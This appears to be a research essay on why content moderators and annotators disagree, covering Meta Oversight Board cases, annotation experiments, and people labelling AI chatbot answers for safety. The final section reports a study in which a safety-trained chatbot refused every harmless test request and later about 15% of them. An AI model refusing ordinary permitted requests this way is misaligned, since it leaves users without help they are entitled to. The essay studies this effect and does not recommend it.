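Meta's guidance may partly explain why the reviewers did not escalate the post, even though that failure looks more like their own fault. Meta said it encouraged them to escalate when in doubt and to pass on "trending" posts. This post had more than 380,000 views, but the company had set no clear threshold for "trending". A reviewer who thinks the rule plainly requires an explicit comparison also has no reason to feel doubt.

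Meta's later commitments also suggest that the rule was the larger problem. The Board wanted the guidance to state that implicit attacks break the policy when people would reasonably understand them. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, the company agreed to remove implicit hate speech only when someone had escalated it and its intent was reasonably clear. Under that approach, a frontline reviewer still should not remove the Knin video but should escalate it, which none of the reviewers did.

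Meta gave two examples to explain its caution. One was a picture of a neo-Nazi rally with the caption "wow". The other showed Hitler with German children next to Angela Merkel with Syrian refugees, captioned "Germany then vs. Germany now". Either post could be promoting hatred or condemning it. If frontline reviewers had to decide which, they would probably catch more videos like the one about Knin, but they would also disagree with each other more often.

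### Exceptions that depend on intent

Reviewers can also disagree when the guidance is too broad, because some apply it literally and others consider its purpose. In the Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023), a transgender and non-binary couple in the United States posted two photos on Instagram, in 2021 and 2022, to raise money for one partner's chest surgery. Both photos showed bare chests with the nipples covered. Meta removed them for sexual solicitation.

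A post counted as implicit solicitation only if it contained an offer or request and also a sexually suggestive element. Meta's internal guidance defined both criteria much more broadly than the public rule did.

| | Public rule | Internal guidance | The couple's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer or request | Must be for something sexual | Includes links to social media profiles and subscription sites | Link to a surgery fundraiser |
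| Suggestive element | Includes sexual poses | Includes bare "female breasts" covered by hands or objects | Chests covered by tape or hands |

A reviewer following the internal guidance could find both criteria met, even though nobody was offering sex. The Board thought the second criterion was not met because the people in the photos did not identify as women. But under that reading, reviewers had to assess gender identity before deciding whether a pose was suggestive. The same pictures were acceptable under Meta's separate nudity rule, which allowed bare chests with covered nipples.

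Meta said that reviewers sometimes removed innocent posts through an "overly-technical application" of its guidance. It gave the example of a model who strikes a suggestive pose and tags the photographer as credit. The tag counts as contact information, so the post meets both tests. Meta expected reviewers to notice that the model was not soliciting sex, although it generally told them not to infer what users intended.

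Human reviewers cleared the 2021 photo after three users reported it, then another reviewer removed it after a fourth report. Reviewers cleared the 2022 photo twice after software flagged it, and removed it the third time. Human reviewers upheld both removals on appeal.

A post that stays up can therefore be reviewed repeatedly, while a single removal takes it down unless an appeal succeeds. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of removing a borderline photo, the chance that it will be removed within four reviews is 59%. Posts that attract many reports are more likely to come down even if no individual reviewer is biased against them. The owner of the Arabic account told the Board that homophobic trolls reported its posts en masse.

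Other exceptions, like the one that eventually allowed the Indian bus video, are not available to frontline reviewers. Having more reviewers judge that video would probably have produced more agreement on removal without making the result more accurate.

The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) raised a similar problem. Instagram users posted two videos of dead and badly injured people after the Iranian authorities' violent crackdown on protests in January 2026. One caption called what the footage showed a violation of human dignity, and the other said the footage revealed the true scale of the tragedy. Meta removed both videos, then restored them with a warning screen and an age limit after the Board asked about them.

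The policy banned videos of visible innards outside medical settings but also said it left room for raising awareness. In 2022 the Board had recommended that Meta allow such videos, behind a warning screen, when users were documenting human rights abuses. Meta decided to keep removing them by default and to consider context only when a case was escalated. A frontline reviewer who removed the Iranian videos could therefore have been following instructions. However, Meta also pointed out that the bodies were in bags in a medical setting, which a reviewer might have been able to take into account.

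This was a summary decision, a shorter ruling for cases in which Meta has already admitted a mistake. It does not specify how many people reviewed the videos or whether software removed them, so it can't be used to determine whether reviewers disagreed. It does show that the problem had persisted. Meta's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) lists four more posts from August and September 2025 that the Board had ruled on in April.

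### What reviewers could not see or did not know

Sometimes reviewers agree because they all lack the same information. In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem across eight images, criticising President Javier Milei's government and people who would not protest against it. The second image used two slurs, one for gay men and one for trans women, to describe groups readers might not consider themselves part of.

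Software flagged one of the poem's eight images and sent it to a reviewer who could not see the other seven. The reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer upheld the decision. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* concluded that it was "virtually impossible" to recognise an acceptable use of the slurs from that image alone. The fourth image contained one of the same slurs but stayed up because the software had not flagged it. Meta had treated two parts of one poem differently, and no reviewer had compared them.

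Reviewers might have made the wrong decision even if they had seen the whole poem. Meta told the Board that reviewers could consider a user's intent when it was "clear on the face of the content", and gave the example of someone who writes that they denounce the use of a slur, which poets seldom do. The Board thought that either the missing images or the narrow guidance alone would have led to the wrong decision.

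The case also shows how much Instagram's tools can affect the outcome. In 2021, when reviewers found a violation in one image of the Arabic carousel, Meta had to remove all the images, although on Facebook it could have removed just one. By 2025 it could remove a single image on Instagram, which kept the rest of the Argentine poem online but without part of its argument. Gay Sonoma, a local news outlet, reported on another carousel case in which reviewers focused on one image although the slur was elsewhere in the post.

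Time can also limit what reviewers see. On 3 January 2023, two months after Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidential election, a Facebook user posted a video of a Brazilian general urging people to go to Congress and the Supreme Court. Later in the video, a fire burned in the square where those buildings stand, with a call in Portuguese to come to Brasília and storm it. Five days after the post, Bolsonaro's supporters broke into the buildings.

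Seven reviewers examined the video and all decided that it broke no rule, according to the Oversight Board's *Brazilian general's speech* (2023). They were based in Europe, but Meta said they were fluent in Portuguese and had the cultural knowledge to review Brazilian posts. None escalated the video. Meta removed it on 20 January, after the Board had shortlisted the case.

Meta offered three possible explanations. Reviewers might have misread the call to action as neutral commentary, partly because it lacked punctuation. They might have struggled to keep up with instructions about high-risk events, which came from several sources. Or they might not have seen the part that broke the rules. The video lasted 92 seconds, and Meta had previously told the Board that reviewers could not always watch videos in full.

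The third explanation is particularly plausible because of how Meta interpreted the rule. Meta said that the references to besieging the buildings were not enough on their own to count as a call for forced entry, and that the post broke the rule because it combined the words about storming Brasília with the picture of the burning square. A moderator who read the caption and watched the general speak, but missed the later images, could have applied the rule correctly to everything they saw.

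The rule also depended on information outside the video. It covered calls to enter buildings such as Congress only while Meta classified the surrounding area as a "temporary high-risk location". Meta had classified all of Brazil this way since September 2022. A reviewer who had missed this classification would have had no reason to apply the rule.

Seven matching decisions are weaker evidence of a common misreading than the 40 about Knin. If each reviewer independently had a 70% chance of missing the violation, all seven would miss it about 8% of the time. Without recorded reasons, Meta could only guess which explanation was right, so it would not know how to fix the problem. More viewing time might help reviewers who never reached the end of the video, but those who had never heard about the classification would need clearer instructions.

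### One decision copied many times

Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break the rules. Software compares posts with these banks and can remove matches without human review. This prevents two reviewers from disagreeing about the same picture, but it also spreads any mistake made in adding the picture to the bank.

In 2022 the Board ruled on a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a person with batons. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of images that its software removes automatically, and many users' posts lost it. By the time the Board took the case, 215 users had appealed and 98% of them had won, yet the image was still in the bank. A system that should have treated identical posts alike had produced like-case inconsistency, because users who appealed usually got their posts back and those who didn't appeal did not.

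The case also makes the overturn rates that platforms publish harder to interpret. The main fault was one mistaken addition to a bank, which went uncorrected and led to more than 200 successful appeals. A reader who saw only the total might assume that hundreds of reviewers had made separate mistakes.

Software can also copy decisions to leave posts up. In the Knin case, once reviewers had found no violation a certain number of times within a set period, an automated system began rejecting new reports without human review. This is a sensible defence against mass reporting, which might otherwise continue until a reviewer agreed to remove the post. But the system treated repeated agreement as proof that the decision was correct. The Oversight Board suspected that the system also made reviewers less likely to notice that the video was spreading widely and needed escalation.

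### Recommendations and Meta's response

Meta must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations within 60 days but can decline them, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counted 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by December 2025. In an appendix on the same period, Meta listed 30 recommendations about enforcement. Of these, 7 were complete, 13 were in progress, 9 were long-term projects, and 1 was due no further updates.

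The Oversight Board assesses for itself what Meta has done. The table below uses an undated version of that assessment covering the main cases from 2021 and 2022, so Meta may have done more since.

| Case | What the Board recommended | The Board's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaiming Arabic words | Translate the internal guidance into Modern Standard Arabic | Omitted, declined or reframed |
| Reclaiming Arabic words | Explain how Meta enforces its slur lists in each market | Implemented |
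| Knin cartoon | State that the hate speech rule covers implicit references | Partly implemented |
| Colombian police cartoon | Recheck banked images that often lead to successful appeals | Progress reported |
| Colombian police cartoon | Publish error rates for the image banks | Omitted, declined or reframed |
| Wampum belt | Test whether second reviewers are more accurate if they know a decision is contested | Reported by Meta, without published proof |
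| Wampum belt | Measure accuracy on exceptions to the hate speech rule, including the effect of a reviewer's location | Implemented |

In the Wampum belt case, an earlier dispute, Meta had mistaken Indigenous art for hate speech. The case's two recommendations are the most useful for studying inconsistency because they called for measurements. Telling second reviewers that a user has contested a decision might make them check the exceptions more carefully, but it might also make them doubt correct decisions. Meta would therefore need to compare their answers with a trustworthy reference decision, not just count the removals they reversed.

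Testing accuracy on the exceptions separately matters for a similar reason. Most slurs that reviewers see may be plain insults. If 95% of posts containing a slur are attacks, a reviewer who removes every post containing a slur will be right 95% of the time but wrong about every legitimate use. In the Arabic case, Meta told the Board that it routinely measured accuracy on hate speech, but not specifically reviewers' ability to recognise reclaimed slurs. It also said it would be difficult to find a suitable sample of posts that fell under the exceptions.

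Meta could test the translation recommendation fairly easily by giving comparable groups of Arabic-speaking reviewers the guidance in either English or Arabic and comparing their decisions on the same posts. Instead, the company and the Board argued about whether fluency in English was enough. The five conflicting reviews are compatible with either view, because nobody knows how the same reviewers would have decided with Arabic guidance.

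After the poem case, the Oversight Board recommended that reviewers be able to see every image in a carousel, though it recognised that this could slow reviews. In its August 2026 decision on the bus videos, the Board asked Meta to make its internal guidance on secretly filmed sexual images match the public rule. It also wanted a broader exception for posts that condemn sexual violence. Matching the two texts would remove one source of confusion, but reviewers would still have to decide whether a video was raising awareness or using someone's distress to attract an audience.

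### How far the cases generalise

The Board chooses difficult or important cases, usually after someone has complained twice. In most of the cases here, Meta had admitted its mistake before the Board ruled. Millions of correct decisions about spam and nudity would never reach the Board, so reviewers' error rate in its cases does not indicate their overall error rate.

The number of reviews also depends on what the first reviewers decided. A post that stays up can collect dozens of reviews as people keep reporting it, whereas a post that comes down may get only one more, if its author appeals. The two matching decisions on the Argentine poem are therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than the 40 on the Knin cartoon. The Board also does not know whether reviewers could see earlier decisions on the same post. If they could, their agreement would be less informative.

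Most of the details come from Meta, which does not always have them or allow the Board to publish them. Software flagged the couple's photos, but Meta could not say which rules some of that software was meant to enforce, because too much time had passed. In the poem case, Meta refused to let the Board publish information about when reviewers can see a full carousel.

The Board's conclusions are also open to dispute. It decided that the Knin cartoon was a threat of violence as well as hate speech, because the tractor referred to a real and violent expulsion. Meta thought the link to violence was not explicit enough. In the poem case, Meta and the Board agreed that the post should stay up, but for different reasons. Meta thought the poet was mainly condemning Milei's government, while the Board put more weight on the criticism of people who failed to protest.

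Oversight Board members also disagree with one another. In a 2025 case about two videos, one of a transgender woman in a women's bathroom and one of a transgender athlete, a majority found no call to exclude either person. A minority thought that the overall intent was clear and that both videos had broken the hate speech rules in force when Meta reviewed them. The members all had the same text, the same videos and plenty of time, so a frontline reviewer who agreed with the minority would have been wrong only because most members voted the other way.

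## Experiments on what makes reviewers agree

Nobody recorded why Meta's five reviewers split over the Arabic post, but experiments make the causes of disagreement easier to identify. Researchers give the same posts to comparable groups of people, change one thing for one group, such as the wording of the rules, and compare the answers. In the experiments below, researchers recruited online workers, Reddit users and other members of the public, who are easier to find than professional reviewers but work under very different conditions.

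### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

In 2016 researchers at the University of Duisburg-Essen wanted to collect German tweets about refugees and label those that were hate speech. Six of them first labelled about 500 tweets, with two people judging each one (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*). They knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their agreement was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

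They then tested whether a written definition would improve agreement. They asked 56 people to judge whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Twenty-five of them, chosen at random, saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for both groups on every question, and the definition did not consistently raise it. At that level, two participants would disagree about whether a tweet was hate speech roughly a third of the time.

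Seeing Twitter's definition made participants want to ban more tweets but did not make them agree with one another more. Participants who did not see it called 40% of the tweets hate speech but would have banned only 18%. Those who saw it called 33% hate speech and would have banned 33%, and they answered the two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. A company that looked only at its removal rate might think that such a rule had worked.

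Twitter's rule banned promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, because of their race, religion or certain other traits, but it did not define an attack. Ross and colleagues cite the claim that refugees will live off "our money", which is a generalisation and may be unfair but is not obviously hate speech. Someone who has just read the rule still has to decide whether this claim is an attack.

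In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) compared a short definition with a much fuller text. They randomly divided 60 British crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online, into three groups of 20. Every worker judged the same 200 English tweets.

| What the group received | How often two workers disagreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
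| A question about their personal opinion | 26.1% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 27.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 6.3% | 0.78 |

The short definition said that a post was hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members. It worked no better than Twitter's rule had in the German experiment. Workers who received it also tended to disagree about the same tweets as workers who gave their personal opinions, so they probably used their own ideas of what "abusive" meant.

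The detailed guidelines, by contrast, eliminated more than three quarters of the disagreement. The agreement expected by chance was roughly 70% in all three groups, so the increase in agreement was not a side effect of how kappa is calculated.

The two experiments' results are consistent, because Ross and colleagues tested the kind of short text that also made no difference in the British experiment. A platform's public rule on hate speech, without the internal guidance, may similarly do little to help reviewers agree.

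As printed in the paper's appendix, the prompt for the detailed group also told workers to disregard their personal feelings, while the short-definition prompt did not. That instruction alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the groups, but it may have contributed.

The tweets were also supposed to be difficult, since each had split three earlier annotators two to one, meaning that two of the three possible pairs (67%) disagreed. Yet when 20 new workers gave their personal opinions on the same tweets, pairs disagreed only 26% of the time. Some tweets had probably split the earlier annotators by chance, so the set may have been less difficult than those splits suggest.

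The experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows that a written text can replace people's own definitions with a common one. It does not show that the common definition is good, because they did not score the answers against a reference decision.

### Judging a violation or describing the facts

Detailed guidelines often break a broad question into narrower ones, such as whether a post mentions a protected group. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that combining the answers to the narrow questions doesn't give the same result as asking the broad one.

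The researchers wrote rules for an imaginary discussion forum that prohibited threats, obscene language, and negative comments about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics. They then had workers in the United States and Canada judge 2,000 real comments. One group did not see the rules and said only whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a comment as a violation if a worker found any of the three. Another group read the rules, decided whether the comment broke them and then selected the reasons. Twenty workers from each group judged every comment.

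Workers' descriptions of the facts yielded more violations than the other method, although the two should give the same result, since a comment broke the rules if and only if it had one of the features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for comments, but 15 to 20 points in parallel tests with photos of school meals and pet dogs.

A gap of a few percentage points can decide a borderline case. Suppose 54% of people describe a comment in a way that makes it a violation, but 47% say it breaks the rules. A majority vote would remove the comment under the first method and keep it under the second.

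Part of the gap may arise because checking three features gives a person three chances to make a mistake. Someone who wrongly sees each feature in 5% of harmless comments would flag about 14% of them. This can't explain the whole gap, because workers judging violations were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features across the four sets of rules that the researchers tested.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone. They did not test this explanation, but the German participants who saw no definition behaved similarly, calling 40% of tweets hate speech while wanting to ban only 18%.

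The evidence is weaker for individual comments than for the average. The two groups' answers differed significantly on only 3.5% of comments, and the researchers' test could produce that many differences by chance. When the researchers told a new group of workers who described the facts that the purpose was to identify respectful comments, the figure rose to about 10%. Knowing the purpose therefore did not bring workers' answers closer to those of the workers who judged violations, so missing context is an unlikely cause of the gap.

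This experiment measured how strict people were, not how often they disagreed. Still, a platform that used both methods could treat similar posts differently. If one office asked reviewers for a verdict and another calculated it from their factual answers, the second would probably remove more posts, even if reviewers within each office agreed just as often.

In Facebook's questions-first trial, by contrast, reviewers gave a verdict with either version of the tool, and only the order changed. Balagopalan and colleagues checked the effect of order on a sample of their items and found no significant difference between verdicts workers gave before answering the factual questions and those they gave afterwards. This is mild evidence against Facebook's hope that answering the questions first would improve decisions. However, a rule with three features and no exceptions gives people little to overlook,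 and Facebook's hate speech rule had many exceptions.

### Discussion and the rules it produces

Reviewers at Cognizant discussed breaking news among themselves and sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. Discussion might still make their decisions more predictable. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) tested whether an online jury would decide similar cases in similar ways.

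A jury that remembers its first verdict may repeat it just to seem consistent. The researchers therefore brought the same people back together but changed the pseudonyms they saw, so that they did not realise they had deliberated together before. Juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that whoever spoke first might push a jury in a different direction each time.

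According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the experiment involved 1,403 participants and 259 trials, and juries gave consistent decisions about 63% of the time. The researchers also combined the decisions of people who had not talked to each other, and these artificial groups were consistent only about 46% of the time. If the verdicts were a choice between two options, 46% is no better than chance, and 63% is not much better.

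The figure may be low because the majority in a closely divided group can flip when just one member changes sides. Discussion may make a group's decision firmer. Hu and colleagues found that juries were consistent partly because discussion strengthened the opinion most members held at the start.

This kind of consistency may do little for users whose posts go to different juries. Suppose 60% of people would remove a post, and every five-person jury adopts the view most of its members started with. Two randomly chosen juries would then disagree 43% of the time, compared with 48% for two individuals. They could disagree this often even if each jury was very sure of its verdict and would give it again the following week.

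The result also raises the question of whether panels in Venire, the experimental Reddit tool, would judge similar comments consistently, because their members vote without talking. Venire's simulations tested only whether a panel matched the majority view of a given comment, which it can do even if its members would vote differently on a similar comment later.

Platforms could instead use discussion to write better rules, then give those rules to people who did not take part in it. Meta does something like this when its policy staff turn a recurring problem into an entry in Known Questions. In the *Judgment Sieve* experiment, Chen and Zhang tried a version of this approach with crowd workers, who rated how toxic 50 comments were.

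The researchers asked each rater to mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point, to separate a rater's own doubt from disagreement between raters. A wide range meant that the rater found the comment ambiguous. Two narrow ranges at opposite ends of the scale meant that the raters disagreed and that each was confident in their rating.

Wide ranges are more likely to overlap by accident, so the measure corrects for their width:

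agreement = (overlap ÷ width of the rater's own range) − width of the other rater's range

Suppose one person marks 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another marks 0.3 to 0.7. The overlap of 0.1 is half of the first person's range. A range as wide as the second person's would cover about 0.4 of the first person's range by chance, so the first person's agreement score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, slightly better than chance. The researchers added up these scores across all the other raters of a comment, averaged the totals and reversed the sign to measure disagreement.

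A separate group of workers then discussed the comments in twos and threes and proposed guidelines that might prevent similar disputes. The researchers added five of these guidelines to the instructions for new raters. This reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth of comments but had no significant effect across all 50 comments. Under one guideline, statements about policies, as opposed to people, were not toxic. This is clear but seldom relevant. Under another, condescending statements were likely to be toxic, which applies more widely, but raters can still disagree about what is condescending.

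In a parallel task, workers rated how similar pairs of words were. New guidelines, such as a rule that opposites count as similar, reduced disagreement by 22.2% on the most disputed pairs but made workers less certain of their answers. The researchers thought the guidelines had made workers aware of interpretations they would otherwise have missed. A content moderator who learns of an exception may likewise start to doubt decisions that used to seem obvious.

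The improvement on toxic comments comes from very little data. The most disputed tenth was five comments, and five people rated each one under each set of instructions. Comments with extreme scores also tend to look less extreme when new people rate them, even if nothing else has changed. A third group of raters provides a partial check on this, because they saw each comment with the post it replied to but without the new guidelines. Their disagreement on the same five comments did not fall significantly, so chance is probably not the full explanation.

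### Binding precedents

A reviewer can also compare a post with earlier decisions. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Chen and Zhang developed a procedure for this that is loosely based on how courts use precedent. They published the final version of their experiment in 2025.

The moderation task involved 35 Reddit users who frequented r/Games, r/Coronavirus or r/AmItheAsshole (where people ask for opinions on their personal conflicts). Each participant decided whether to keep or remove ten comments. Some worked from the community's written rules. Others saw the 15 most similar past comments, with what moderators had done about each, and marked those that should count as precedents.

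When participants used precedents, the system determined the final result by taking the most common decision among the precedents they had chosen. If there was a tie, it used the decision from the most similar comment. The researchers then compared the results with the community moderators' actual decisions.

| Community | Gain in accuracy over written rules | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
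| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 percentage points | Yes |
| r/Games | 16.0 percentage points | Yes |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 percentage points | No |

The researchers ran a similar test with 60 online workers who rated toxicity on a five-point scale. They treated the average rating from people with similar experiences of online abuse as the correct answer. Precedents increased accuracy by 16.7 points among people who had seen toxic posts but never been a target, and by 19.1 points among those who had been targeted.

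Participants using precedents also gave their own verdict on each post, and were free to ignore the past decisions when doing so. In four of the five groups, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people working from rules. Precedents improved accuracy in those groups only when they were binding, so that participants did not make the final decision. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, people's own verdicts after reading past cases were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on the rules, while binding precedents made no significant difference.

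This suggests that showing reviewers more examples may not be enough. People seem better at recognising that two posts are alike than at treating them alike. A system of binding precedents requires reviewers only to recognise the similarity, and it directly targets inconsistent decisions on similar posts. Reviewers may still disagree about which posts are alike, but the system would record the precedents each of them chose, so a manager could see where their choices differed.

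The samples are again small. The figures for r/Coronavirus come from a single batch of ten comments. If three people judged each comment under each method, as the researchers planned, the 23.3-point gain is seven more correct answers out of 30. The researchers didn't report how often participants agreed with each other. Agreement probably rose along with accuracy, since people who match the same past decisions more often also tend to match each other.

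Accuracy here also means agreement with decisions that may have been wrong. A binding precedent passes on any mistake in the first decision, much as Meta's image bank did with the Colombian police cartoon. It can also preserve an outdated policy. Chen and Zhang checked archived copies to confirm that the communities' rules had not changed significantly over the period. At Facebook, whose rules changed far more often, someone would have had to keep removing outdated precedents.

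### From crowd workers to trained reviewers

Detailed guidelines reduced measured disagreement far more than anything else these researchers tried, mainly by stopping people from using their own definitions of hate speech. Even with the guidelines, two workers still disagreed on 6% of tweets. A reviewer who makes 1,500 decisions a week, as Miguel did in Phoenix, would decide about 90 posts differently from a colleague if all the posts were as difficult as these tweets.

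The cause of the remaining disagreement is hard to determine. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually do not record which guideline they relied on for each label, and proposes that they do so. Without this record, researchers cannot tell whether two people read the same guideline differently or one of them missed it. Two workers may also call a tweet hateful for different reasons and still count as agreeing. Cognizant's auditors would have marked at least one of them wrong, so the 6% might have been higher by their standard.

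Professional reviewers may agree with each other more than crowd workers would if given the same text, especially on situations that come up every week. Meta trains its reviewers, whereas the British crowd workers got a link to a document. Reviewers also see thousands of posts and learn how auditors judge some of their decisions.

But experience does not seem to be enough without precise instructions. The German researchers, who knew the subject, reached an alpha of only 0.38. In the test on science forum comments, experienced volunteer moderators disagreed about 23% of the time, nearly four times as often as the crowd workers with detailed guidelines. This gap suggests that the use of untrained people is not the main reason for low agreement in these experiments. It does not show that crowd workers are better at the job, because the moderators applied a broader set of rules to different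 comments.

The crowd workers' task was much narrower than a professional's. Röttger and colleagues asked one question about one type of violation, and their guidelines stayed the same throughout. A Meta reviewer has to consider many policies, any of which may have changed since the last shift. The crowd workers also all lived in Britain and read posts in English. Meta's reviewers work in many countries and languages, so they have many more opportunities to interpret a rule differently.

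Time pressure is harder to compare. Röttger and colleagues paid workers at least £16 an hour and argued that people need enough time to consult the guidelines. Crowd workers can still earn more by hurrying, but no manager questions their daily output. None of these experiments varied the time available, so they cannot show how much of the benefit of detailed guidelines would remain if reviewers had 30 seconds for each post.

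The researchers also chose posts that people could judge without further context. Ross and colleagues excluded replies, tweets with pictures or links, and tweets they found hard to understand. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang left out comments longer than 280 characters. These choices are sensible in an experiment about wording, but they exclude many of the kinds of posts that caused trouble in the Oversight Board's cases. Better guidelines alone would not have let reviewers understand the Argentine poem from a single image.

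## People labelling AI outputs under written safety rules

AI developers also pay people to apply written rules to large amounts of text. A labeller reads a user's prompt and a model's answer, then decides whether the answer is acceptable under a written policy. The resulting safety label may be "safe" or "unsafe", a score, or a ranking of several answers. Developers use these labels to train or test models.

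*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people scored a chatbot's answers under written safety policies. One policy defined which requests were unsafe. Another set out when the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly or, if the user mentioned self-harm, decline with sympathy. For each prompt, a labeller generated four answers and scored them from 1 to 7. When the chatbot was supposed to refuse, a short, polite refusal earned a 7, a long-winded one scored lower, and an answer with prohibited material got a 1.

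OpenAI used these scores to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The chatbot then learned by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

### How the work compares with platform review

Contractors do much of this work too. Hitachi's GlobalLogic has long supplied Google with "generalist raters" for its search engine, and in 2023 began working on Google's AI products with a group of "super raters", according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Ankers Brailsford, in *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, treats data labelling and content moderation as the two main branches of one outsourced industry, and quotes a description of moderators applying "ever-changing guidelines". OpenAI's labellers also received new instructions as they worked. OpenAI researchers audited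 a sample of labels every week, mainly to find gaps in the instructions, whereas Meta's audits also gave each reviewer an accuracy score.

| | Reviewing posts for a platform | Labelling a model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | A post, sometimes without its surroundings | Usually the prompt and the answer |
| Possible decisions | Keep, remove, add a warning or escalate | Safe or unsafe, a score, or a ranking |
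| Who supplies the reference decision | An auditor or policy team | A researcher, an outside expert or other labellers |
| What a mistake affects | Usually one post | Possibly many later answers, if a model learns from it |

In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform hosting what other people write and a chatbot's developer producing the answer itself. A company might therefore leave up a user's offensive post but not want its own chatbot to write the same words, so labellers can't use the rules for posts unchanged.

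Mistakes can also spread much further. In OpenAI's experiment, safety data made up 1% of the reward model's data, but the first chatbot trained with that reward model refused every request in the test set that it should have answered. The labellers had followed their instructions, which asked them to collect varied answers but didn't say how often a harmless prompt should come with a refusal for them to mark down. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

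The researchers corrected the data by adding refusals as bad examples. The chatbot still refused about 15% of harmless prompts in a human evaluation, compared with 2% for one trained without the safety data.

Not every rating feeds into training this directly. After the guidance for people who rate Google's Gemini chatbot changed, the company said that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work, Android Authority reported. A mistake in that kind of rating would make Google's measurement of the model less accurate without necessarily changing the model.

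### Predictions from platform moderation

If labellers behave like platform reviewers, the evidence on moderation suggests what to expect from them.

| Prediction | Basis in platform moderation | Result for AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers agree more on plain cases than on borderline ones | One of Blackwell's academics said borderline posts cause far more disagreement | Supported |
| They agree least on exceptions that turn on intent | Five Meta reviewers split over reclaimed Arabic slurs | Untested |
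| Detailed rules raise agreement | British crowd workers disagreed on 6% of tweets with detailed guidelines and 28% with a short definition | Supported, though not by a controlled test |
| Detailed rules lead labellers to make the same literal mistakes | Forty reviews cleared the Knin cartoon, which never named its target | Untested |
| Labellers who see too little context will split | A stranger may mistake friends' banter for abuse | Untested |
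| Labels made under old rules survive a rule change | Cognizant's reviewers followed outdated instructions | Supported |
| Reported accuracy depends on who supplies the reference decision | Arab judges rejected most of Facebook's decisions to delete 448 posts | Supported |

Most of the direct evidence comes from researchers who had people label a small sample of answers to check an automated grader. These researchers have a reason to hope for high agreement. Their labellers are often researchers or clinicians, who probably have more time per answer than a contractor working through a queue.

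### Plain and borderline answers

*BabelSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests in 13 language settings, comes close to comparing plain and borderline cases under the same rules. Annotators were given a prompt or a model's answer with the relevant rule, and decided whether the text broke it. Their decisions matched the dataset's labels on 88.1% of the original prompts but only 72.6% of the answers, which the researchers designed to fall near the line between safe and unsafe. Part of the gap may arise because answers are harder to judge than prompts, even when they aren't borderline.

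A language model labelled the dataset, so these figures, like Meta's accuracy scores, do not measure how often people agreed with one another.

*CourtGuard* (2026) measured agreement among three annotators who judged AI answers under a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests. Many of the prompts were jailbreaks, which try to get round a model's safety training. Kappa was a perfect 1.0 on two of the nine sets of answers but 0.475 on the Puzzler set, whose prompts hint at a harmful request instead of stating it. At least one annotator dissented on 36% of the Puzzler answers.

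However, kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree. On another *CourtGuard* set, the annotators were unanimous on 92% of the answers, but their kappa was only 0.53, presumably because almost all the answers received the same label.

*PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that could shift power between people, has a similar problem. Annotators read 60 exchanges and had a kappa of 0.62 on whether the model had refused, but 0.42 on whether its answer was harmful. The rule required harm to be "unambiguous and non-minimal", such as a usable step towards it. The lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean that people agree less about harm, because kappa also depends on how common each label is. The researchers had chosen the sample so that about half the answers were refusals, while most annotators called only 6 of the 60 harmful. With those proportions, two annotators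 would have disagreed about harm roughly 10% of the time, compared with 19% for refusals.

Most of that agreement came from items that neither person flagged, as with the two reviewers who each removed one post in ten. A developer training a model to avoid harmful answers needs reliable labels for the items that at least one person flagged.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a small study, found no clear difference in agreement between representative and borderline cases. Two professionals familiar with mobile apps labelled the actions of AI systems that operate a phone. The 95% confidence interval for their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 to 0.87 on 158 representative outputs and 0.57 to 0.91 on 40 borderline ones. The second range is so wide that agreement on borderline cases could have been much lower or slightly higher.

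The part of the prediction about intent is harder to test because the intent that matters is usually the user's. Under OpenAI's example policy, a chatbot should help someone classify hateful text but not write new hateful text for them. A labeller must work out from the prompt which the user wants. None of these studies compared such cases with otherwise similar ones that had no exception.

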